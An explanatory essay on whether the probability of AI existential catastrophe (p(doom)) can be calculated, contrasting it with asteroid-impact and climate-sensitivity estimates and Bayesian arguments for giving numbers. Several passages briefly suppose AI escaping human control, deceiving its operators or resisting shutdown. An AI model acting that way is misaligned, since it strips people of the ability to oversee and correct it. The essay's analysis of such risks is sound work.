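# Judging the risk of AI catastrophe when its probability cannot be calculated

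## What a probability of catastrophe can be based on

Some people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without power over its own future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, and many researchers and executives give a percentage for how likely they think one is, informally called p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two main paths people fear. People could use very capable AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or they could lose control of the AI itself. Loss of control could come quickly if AI systems begin to build better versions of themselves faster than anyone can follow. Climate scientists can work out much of the risk they study from physics and measurement, but nobody can do that for AI, and governments still have to decide what to do about it.

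The percentages reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that qualification, along with a letter in which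 the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger and called for a multinational treaty on AI. Researchers have often quit AI companies with similar warnings, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. This time, two people who still worked at the company publicly backed the warning, and one of them gave a probability.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and much of the argument that followed was about the 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with a rain forecast, which rests on physics and centuries of records. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people hear a percentage from the head of a science team as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.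 In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called estimating annihilation useless but insisted that AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating.

Part of the trouble was that people inside and outside the industry understood these figures differently. Axios explained that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can mean great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, estimates 10% to 20%, but according to Scribner, he also dismisses all such figures as "gut feeling". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) cited a similar remark by Hinton and asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

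### Frequencies, models and judgement

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to how often similar events have happened, a trusted model that implies it, or personal judgement. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use this division in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to argue against probability estimates of AI catastrophe.

The frequency method works well for car accidents. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash next year, an insurer counts the crashes among similar drivers in past years and divides by the number of drivers. Statisticians call the group of similar cases the reference class. Choosing it takes some judgement even here, since the same person may be a 19-year-old, a rural driver and the owner of a small car, and each of those groups has its own crash rate. But the groups are large, driving conditions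 change little from one year to the next, and the insurer learns within a year whether the estimate was about right.

There are no past cases of human extinction, and there couldn't be any while people are alive to count them. A forecaster can instead use a broader reference class. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects benchmarks from several such classes for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's available resources. The estimate depends heavily on which class the forecaster chooses. There are no extinctions in a class of new technologies but many among species that met a more capable competitor, and we have no data on past outcomes to show which comparison is better.

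Asteroids are a case where a model does the work. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, calculated how often an asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth. Nobody has ever watched one do so, which rules out simply counting hits. They started from a model of the asteroid population, which takes the counts from telescope surveys and corrects them for the objects that the telescopes miss. From it they drew five million simulated asteroids with realistic orbits, and a NASA service that computes trajectories followed each one for 150 years. Three of them hit the Earth. Astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by mid-2023, probably about 46% of the total, so the full number is near 22,800. The rest is arithmetic:

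3 hits ÷ (5,000,000 asteroids × 150 years) = 4 hits per billion asteroids per year

4 per billion × 22,800 asteroids ≈ 9 hits per 100,000 years

That is about one impact every 11,000 years. The result is based on only three hits, so one more or one fewer would have changed it to 12 or 6 per 100,000 years. Still, all but one of the estimates since 1958 that Nugent and colleagues list are between 1 and 10 per 100,000 years, which is modest disagreement about an event no one has seen.

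The figure deserves trust because astronomers can check its parts separately. Mission planners use the same trajectory calculations to fly spacecraft. Decades of new discoveries have barely changed the estimated impact rate, which suggests that the undiscovered asteroids move on much the same orbits as the known ones. (Objects from outside the solar system are a possible exception, and Nugent and colleagues knew of only two.) *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that, for asteroids, even the absence of impacts is direct evidence about the rate, and that with enough such data two people with very different starting beliefs end up at nearly the same number.

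Even so, the model gives only the rate of impacts, and the death toll is harder to estimate. Researchers have few data on worldwide effects, such as dust that blocks out the sun, so they reason from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and the traces of old impacts. They can therefore give a firm probability of an impact but a much less certain one of human extinction. AI researchers cannot give a similarly firm probability, because they have no theory, tested piece by piece like orbital mechanics, for working out what a system more capable than its makers would do.

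The remaining basis is judgement. A football fan who gives the visiting team a 20% chance of winning has not counted identical matches and has no physical theory that predicts the result. The 20% is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes something will happen. A bet can make its meaning precise. If the fan means 20%, a ticket that pays £1 if the visitors win is worth 20 pence to the fan. A p(doom) is also a credence. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, a person who gives 20% is expressing a degree of uncertainty, not claiming to have a reference class or formal model that justifies the exact figure.

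Breaking the question into pieces does not change this. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) combines separate probabilities for 11 claims into a p(doom). The two decimal places don't show how firm the estimate is, since the total was 3.38% a year earlier. Some of the 11 probabilities had gone up, but Robins attributes most of the rise to a change of method. Robins had decided that the previous way of adjusting the total was wrong and had reduced the estimate more than tenfold.

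Judgements differ in quality, and the quality of some can be tested. The standard test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days for which the forecast was 10%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this test to experts who had been used to making vaguer predictions. As Harford describes it, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. This method does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 0.1%, and in 2036 everyone is still alive. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours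 the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

Calibration also needs many forecasts, and a person can make very few about the end of humanity. Such a forecast can therefore be supported only indirectly, by the forecaster's record on other questions, if that skill carries over, or by better ways of collecting opinions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of how researchers estimate the probability of existential hazards, favours more expert elicitation, which uses structured procedures to get probability judgements from specialists. It also calls for researchers to be more critical of the numbers they use.

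### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book that separated chances people can measure from chances they cannot. Knight kept the word "risk" for the measurable kind and wanted uncertainty understood as something "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". Keynes wrote in a 1937 article that for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) quotes both men in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people may know that a course of action could lead to any of five bad outcomes, but they cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that AI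 may be an instance of it.

A single percentage does not show whether further study could reduce the uncertainty behind it. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which study cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which it can. Uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether an unfamiliar coin is fair is epistemic. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads for either coin, but ten heads in a row would be a reason to change the estimate only for the unfamiliar one. The uncertainty in Hubinger's 10% is largely epistemic. His estimate reflects what one well-placed person knows about AI, and new knowledge could raise or lower it a lot.

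Researchers who advise on long-term policy now use the term "deep uncertainty" for any situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement is sufficient, even if each party is confident in its own model. Disagreement about value matters for AI because "doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that leaves everyone alive, so two people can give the same p(doom) and be worried about different things. They may also disagree about how bad a loss of control that everyone survives would be.

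When people say that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, they may mean only that data are lacking. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists missing data, measurement error and sources that lack expertise or honesty as ways information can fall short. These are ordinary problems. An insurer lacks data on a new type of car, for example, but it knows what to record and will know the risk after the cars have been on the road for a few years.

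Lacking a model is worse than lacking data, because then people do not agree on what the data would show. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who start from different ideas of what sort of event the arrival of very capable AI would be. The essay also argues that the chance of a bridge collapsing and a p(doom) of 15% are different types of probability. The lack of a model may well persist, because models are especially prone to error when they have to include assumptions about human behaviour and decisions, as Dent and colleagues observe. Any model of AI catastrophe would need assumptions about how companies, governments and users respond to trouble.

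Finally, the outcome that matters may be one nobody has thought of. Knightian uncertainty in Sunstein's sense still starts from a list of imaginable outcomes, and anything missing from the list gets no probability. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been of little use, because the planners had not thought seriously about what form the computing would take, and much of it went into laptops and game consoles. AI has all three problems. More data would help with the first, but data alone would not supply an agreed model or complete the list of outcomes.

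### Five ways to decide without a trusted number

People have acted despite this uncertainty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is itself a judgement, and people disagree about whether a decision should rest on such a figure.

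There are five competing views on what to do. Some people think forecasters should always give a number, partly because, as *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues, stated probabilities make it possible to track who predicts well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise and an aid to private decisions, but want its numbers kept out of public policy. Others would replace the single number with a range and look for policies that work acceptably across all of it. A fourth group would assign the burden of proof, either to developers to show that their systems are safe or to those who want restrictions to show that the systems are dangerous. A fifth group thinks researchers should build the missing model by dividing the route to catastrophe into steps and gathering evidence on each.

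## How climate science gets its probabilities and where they run out

Climate science shows that a good model can supply probabilities even when there are no past cases to count. Humans have never doubled the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, yet climate scientists can give a range for the warming that would follow and a probability that the true figure lies inside it. They estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide stayed at twice its pre-industrial level. The method doesn't cover the whole risk from climate change, and experts disagree about the rest much as they do about AI.

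### A probability from physics

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. When there is more of it, the Earth warms until it again gives off as much energy as it receives from the sun. If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, in ways that are harder to work out. Together, these responses, called feedbacks, amplify the original warming.

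Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, combine all the feedbacks into one number, f. Each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees. If f is 0.65, the first 1.2°C causes another 0.78°C, which causes another 0.51°C, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total settles at about 3.4°C. With ΔT0 for the warming without feedbacks and ΔT for the total, the formula is:

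ΔT = ΔT0 + f × ΔT, and therefore ΔT = ΔT0 ÷ (1 − f)

Scientists can estimate f by adding up the separate feedbacks. One comparison of climate models that Roe and Baker cite gives 0.31 for water vapour (together with a related change in how quickly air cools with height), 0.22 for clouds and 0.09 for snow and ice, for a total of 0.62. Most of the difference between the models comes from clouds.

To show how uncertainty about f affects the temperature, Roe and Baker use a bell curve centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13. On that curve there is about a two-thirds chance that f lies between 0.52 and 0.78, and about a 95% chance that it lies between 0.39 and 0.91. Putting those values into the formula gives:

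| f | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
| --- | --- |
| 0.39 | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | 13.3°C |

Lowering f from 0.65 to 0.52 reduces warming by 0.9°C, while raising it by the same amount adds 2.0°C. This happens because the formula divides by 1 − f, which gets closer to zero as f rises, so each further increase in f adds more warming than the last. Even if scientists are equally likely to have put f too high or too low, the probability distribution for warming therefore has a long upper tail. Scientists use some judgement in choosing the bell curve for f, but that curve and the formula then determine the probability of any given amount of warming.

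Roe and Baker concluded from this that foreseeable improvements in understanding feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. They expected the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to give much the same range as before. Hannart (2009), in *Reduction of Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, replied that even in Roe and Baker's framework, narrowing the spread of the feedbacks narrows the range for sensitivity almost in proportion. Roe and Baker were right about the next report. The IPCC's range was 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. But scientists later narrowed it, partly because they stopped relying on feedbacks alone.

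### Several kinds of evidence about one number

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combines studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the industrial revolution, and evidence about ancient climates. For each possible value of climate sensitivity, it estimates how probable all this evidence would be if that value were correct. It gives a low probability to values that fit the evidence badly.

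Each kind of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others. The warming so far makes a very low sensitivity hard to believe, but it is a poor guide to how high the sensitivity could be, because nobody knows exactly how much warming pollution particles have hidden by reflecting sunlight. The last ice age is a better guide to the upper end. If the climate were extremely sensitive, the Earth should have been colder then than geologists think it was. For the sensitivity to be around 1.5°C or lower, scientists would have to be wrong about clouds, the effect of pollution, and the temperatures of both a warm period and an ice age.

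Sherwood and colleagues found a 66% chance that climate sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7°C. Their measure is based on the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide and is slightly lower than the full equilibrium value. They then repeated the calculation with different starting assumptions, and with whole categories of evidence left out. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C. They also replaced many of their bell curves with curves that give extreme values more probability, and this raised the top of the 90% range only from 4.7 to 4.9°C.

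The IPCC reached similar figures in its Sixth Assessment Report. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, assessed each kind of evidence separately before combining them:

| Evidence | Central estimate | 90% range, or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of feedbacks | 3.4°C | 2.1 to 7.7°C |
| Warming since the 19th century | 2.5 to 3.5°C | above 1.8°C |
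| Ancient climates | 3.3 to 3.4°C | above 1.5°C |
| Patterns across climate models, checked against observations | 2.4 to 3.3°C | 1.5 to 5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2 to 5°C |

On the feedback evidence alone, a sensitivity of 7°C would be quite possible. It becomes improbable because it also has to fit everything else.

Even climate scientists used judgement to get their probabilities. Forster and colleagues rounded to the nearest half degree and set the ends of the 66% range about halfway between the best estimate and the ends of the 90% range. Sherwood and colleagues write that every step of their method involves judgements or models, and that understanding how the evidence fits together matters at least as much as the probabilities. But other scientists can change any one of these judgements and see how much it affects the result.

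The IPCC reports the results in a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The two scales can appear together, as in the very likely range for climate sensitivity, which runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with only medium confidence because scientists still can't rule out a higher value. A p(doom) normally comes without a confidence rating, so a listener can't tell whether 10% rests on strong evidence or means "I really don't know".

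Forster and colleagues decided that climate sensitivity did not call for the language of deep uncertainty. They thought it improbable that all the lines of evidence were wrong in the same direction, and no single line had much effect on the result. They did not simply trust the climate models. The newest generation of models gave a wider range of sensitivities than the previous one, 1.8 to 5.6°C instead of 2.1 to 4.7°C. Researchers had run a few of the models with very high sensitivities on ancient climates, and these produced temperatures outside the ranges that geologists had inferred.

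New evidence is still changing the estimate of climate sensitivity. Satellites show more ice in clouds than most climate models contain. As the air warms, cloud ice turns to liquid and the clouds reflect more sunlight, so models with too little ice understate a cooling effect. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this and lowers the 66% range from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C, although the correction is based on only eight models. *Paleoclimate Pattern Effects in the Pliocene and Last Glacial Maximum* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) better accounts for how ancient ice sheets and vegetation affected ocean temperatures, and gives a best estimate of 2.8°C with a 66% range of 2.4–3.4°C.

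Some evidence counts against a low climate sensitivity. According to Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C fail to reproduce satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that the planet has recently been gaining heat faster than the models projected. However, Lewis (2025), an independent researcher, argues that the statistical method of Sherwood and colleagues contained errors and defends a substantially lower estimate. These researchers are arguing about the same quantity, and each can identify the measurement or calculation they think the others got wrong.

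### Emission scenarios without probabilities

Researchers can use climate sensitivity to estimate how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit. They therefore write scenarios describing how emissions might develop and calculate the warming for each. Sherwood and colleagues did this for four widely used scenarios. The chance of passing roughly 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures by late this century was 17% in the scenario with the deepest emission cuts, and 83%, 92% and more than 99% in the other three.

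The chance of passing 2°C depends on the probability of each of the four scenarios, and Sherwood and colleagues explicitly make no claim about those probabilities. With the same physics, the chance is 73% if all four are equally probable and 39% if the lowest scenario has a 70% probability and the others 10% each.

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios and declined to say which were more probable. Climate researchers argued about that decision in *Nature* the following year. In *What is "dangerous" climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a threat is. He argued that if the experts who wrote the scenarios did not supply probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

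Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, they argued, but future emissions depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. A scenario combines connected assumptions about population, income and technology, and nobody can observe how often such combinations come true. They feared that a probability based on expert opinion would hide the uncertainty instead of expressing it.

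Later events gave Schneider some support. Sherwood and colleagues point out that people have sometimes presented the highest of the four scenarios as "business as usual", although it is better seen as a worst case. Readers who had no official probabilities did supply their own, and some chose badly. But this doesn't answer Grübler and Nakicenovic's deeper objection that a probability for future emissions is partly a prediction of what governments will do, and governments would read the prediction before acting.

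### Collapse, damage and fat tails

Scientists also cannot always derive a firm probability from physics, even when emissions are fixed. Ice sheets can break up through processes that have been observed only briefly and on a small scale. The IPCC said in 2021 that, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, well above its likely range. It had only medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The physical laws governing these systems are known, but a collapse may depend on a threshold, and nobody has watched a modern ice sheet or ocean current cross one.

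The economic damage from large amounts of warming is even harder to estimate. The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, a model that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the harm from warming. In its 2016 version, 2°C of warming reduces world income by about 1%, and 6°C by 8.5%. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), the economist Martin Weitzman used a formula that also gives about 1% at 2°C but 50% at 6°C. The two formulas differ about sixfold at the high temperatures where a catastrophe would occur. Data on the present economy can't show which is right, because the formulas nearly agree over the range of temperatures for which there are data.

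Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this kind of ignorance could undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. His argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values drops slowly, whereas in a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve it drops so fast that they soon stop mattering. In Roe and Baker's formula, for example, the probability of each further degree at very high temperatures falls roughly with the square of the temperature, so 40°C is about a quarter as probable as 20°C. If damage rises with the square of the temperature, the two effects cancel out, each extra degree adds about the same amount to the expected damage, and the total grows without limit.

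Weitzman's argument doesn't depend on the Earth warming by 40°C, which won't happen, or on people losing more than everything they have. Economists usually assume that losing £100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and some standard formulas put no limit on how bad things become as income approaches zero. Weitzman also pointed out that people must infer the size of the tail from limited data, which contain almost nothing about extreme outcomes, and that accounting for this ignorance makes the tail fatter. Together, these can make the expected loss infinite. An economist can get a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, but the recommended policy may then depend mostly on the limit chosen. Weitzman concluded that economists should be much less confident in calculations that leave out the extremes, not that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate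 change.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as people become poorer. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of extinction from any source, and no society behaves like that. Nordhaus also tried extreme assumptions in DICE and found economic catastrophe only when he combined a very sensitive climate, very steep damages and a failure by governments to respond. Governments have decades to notice that warming is worse than expected and to cut emissions faster.

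Research on climate sensitivity has since weakened one part of Weitzman's case. The most cautious calculation by Sherwood and colleagues puts the top of the 90% range at 5.7°C, and allowing for fatter tails changed their results only slightly. Research has not similarly reduced the uncertainty about the damage at 6°C, so his argument is now stronger about damages than about temperature. Nordhaus's point about learning depends on warming being gradual enough for people to change course. Those who fear that AI could escape human control within months or days don't expect to have that chance.

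### How AI differs

The climate calculation begins with laws of radiation that physicists can test in a laboratory. AI researchers have also found some regularities, called scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. But these laws are curves fitted to earlier training runs, and researchers can't tell from the error in predicting text whether a system would deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

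Climate scientists can also test their ideas against past climates very different from today's. When some researchers suggested that global warming could set off a large, self-sustaining instability, Forster and colleagues checked the idea against 65 million years of temperature records. They found no evidence of anything on that scale, except possibly in one episode when the Earth was already more than 10°C warmer than it is now. AI researchers have a detailed record of existing systems, but a p(doom) mostly concerns systems more capable than these.

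Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence about AI than about climate. Sherwood and colleagues argue that if the true climate sensitivity were 1°C, several separate lines of evidence would be highly unlikely to point to about 3°C, even if each was prone to error. That reasoning works because a satellite measurement doesn't depend on what geologists find in ancient sediments. Two AI researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% may have read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so their agreement could reflect a single argument that both found convincing.

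AI also lacks a clear baseline, meaning an account of what would happen if nobody tried to reduce the risk. Asteroids would hit the Earth at the same rate if there were no people, so astronomers can calculate the risk first and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. Climate researchers can similarly imagine a world without climate policy. They may disagree about its emissions, but they know what to leave out. A coal plant that captures its carbon dioxide has no more electricity to sell than one that doesn't, so carbon capture is easy to identify as a measure against climate change. An AI company, by contrast, has commercial reasons to make its systems follow instructions and avoid costly mistakes. That work is often both product development and risk reduction, and a company that did none of it would have little to sell.

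This makes many p(doom) figures ambiguous. A person who gives 10% might mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after the extra precautions they expect frightened governments to take. Two people could agree about how dangerous the technology is and still give very different numbers because one expects a stronger response. An estimate that already includes the response is also a poor guide to how strong the response should be. If people put the probability of a catastrophe near zero because they expect governments to prevent it, the low number is no reason for governments to do nothing.

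People react to climate forecasts too, but their reactions affect warming mostly by changing emissions, which researchers can measure and vary in their scenarios. The warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A warning about AI could lead one company to test its systems more carefully and a government to speed up its own programme for fear of falling behind. No one can say with much confidence which effect would be larger.

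Climate scientists have an outcome that they can measure, but studies have defined climate sensitivity vaguely or in different ways, which Sherwood and colleagues think created apparent disagreements. They chose one definition and converted all the evidence to it. That is difficult to do for existential catastrophe, partly because people mean different things by "doom". Also, a loss of human control counts only if it is permanent, and nobody alive at the time could be sure that it was.

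*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot even list the relevant events for the most advanced AI, which is a deeper difficulty than measuring a known outcome. It groups climate with medicines and workplace safety, as fields in which analysts generally know what can go wrong and have models of how often it happens and how bad it is. That description seems too generous to climate science, given how little is known about the effects of 6°C of warming on the world's economy and politics. It fits temperature and sea level much better.

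### A difference of degree?

Human choices make both climate risk and AI risk hard to estimate, but they are only part of the difficulty with AI. If climate scientists knew exactly how much carbon dioxide people would emit in every year of this century, they could give a probability of passing 2°C, and other scientists could check how they got it. Even if we knew exactly which AI systems companies would build, how they would train them, and what safeguards they would use, there would still be no accepted way to calculate the probability that people lose control of those systems.

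The sceptic has a stronger case about the later stages of climate risk. If we knew that the world would warm by 6°C, physics could help us predict the heat, rainfall and rising seas, but not how states would deal with famine or mass migration. A "p(doom)" for climate change, meaning the probability that civilisation would collapse, would therefore rest largely on judgement, just as one for AI does. Comparing p(doom) with climate sensitivity is a little unfair, because p(doom) is the probability of a final catastrophe and climate sensitivity describes an early step on the way to it. But climate researchers have firm estimates for several early steps, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

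It could become possible to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count harm from drugs. In climate science, a 1979 report proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity without attaching a probability to it. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, with a probability of at least 66%, and the range narrowed substantially only in 2020 and 2021. That progress took four decades, even though scientists already understood the basic physics. Coxon's warning about AI was for the end of this decade, which would leave researchers much less time.

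## The case for always giving a number

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before anyone has a trusted model of the risk. People who think forecasters should always give a number argue that these decisions depend on a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Philosophers call these people subjective Bayesians. They treat every probability as a person's degree of belief, which the person revises as evidence comes in, so even an event that has never happened can have a probability.

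### Decisions as bets

Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on a precaution that would prevent an accident costing £100 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the accident is above the break-even point of 1%. A minister who turns it down because of the cost is acting as if the probability were below 1%. Declining to give a figure only makes that judgement harder for others to challenge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly observes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even without an explicit forecast.

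Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they are starting from. He made this point in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s. Karger wants a similar record for existential risk, so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and explain why.

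Narayanan and Kapoor want probability estimates of AI catastrophe kept out of policy. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that they make forecasts too. They think restricting AI development would increase the risk, and they favour policies compatible with a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase, and which range they mean.

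This argument does not establish a precise probability. The minister who rejects the precaution would make the same decision whether they believed the chance was 0.9% or one in a billion. Some people choose by rules that use no probabilities, such as picking the option with the least bad worst case.

### Why the numbers have to fit together

Subjective Bayesians have a separate argument, based on betting, for why a person's credences should obey the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey set it out in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The football fan who thinks a ticket paying £1 is worth 20 pence should be as willing to sell it at that price as to buy it. If your credences break the rules, a bookmaker who knows no more than you do can offer you a set of bets that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets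 a Dutch book.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a large city by 2030. A colleague then describes a fuller story, in which there is such a blackout and the government responds with a strict AI law. The person finds this easy to picture and gives it 30%. A bookmaker can now sell the person a ticket on the fuller story for 30 pence and buy from them a ticket on the blackout for 20 pence. The person is already 10 pence down, and it can only get worse:

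| What happens | Ticket on the fuller story | Ticket on the blackout | Person's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No blackout | nothing | nothing | −£0.10 |
| Blackout and law | receives £1 | pays £1 | −£0.10 |
| Blackout but no law | nothing | pays £1 | −£1.10 |

Giving the fuller story a higher probability than the blackout breaks the rules of probability, because the story can't happen without the blackout. Credences allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss exactly when they break these rules.

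The Dutch book argument doesn't need real bookmakers, so it can apply to human extinction even though nobody could collect on the bet. The guaranteed loss shows that the person's beliefs contradict each other. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes people will buy and sell at the same price. Someone who would pay at most 5 pence for a ticket, and sell it for no less than 20 pence, can refuse both to buy and to sell at any price in between. The argument therefore shows that people's single probabilities must be consistent with each other, but not that everyone must have a single probability for everything.

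### Words and numbers

Many people who reject p(doom) still call a catastrophe "very unlikely". Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that such phrases are also forecasts, only less clear ones. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require breaking known physical laws. A forecaster could invent more phrases to mark the difference, or just use percentages. Hickman cites a survey that asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to various phrases of this kind, and their answers for the same phrase differed.

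Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine", President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Hickman asks how a reader was supposed to combine those statements. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters might give different estimates of AI risk if researchers repeated the exercise, and Hickman replies that tracking such changes is part of the point. But Ukraine is a single, favourable example, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they had been right.

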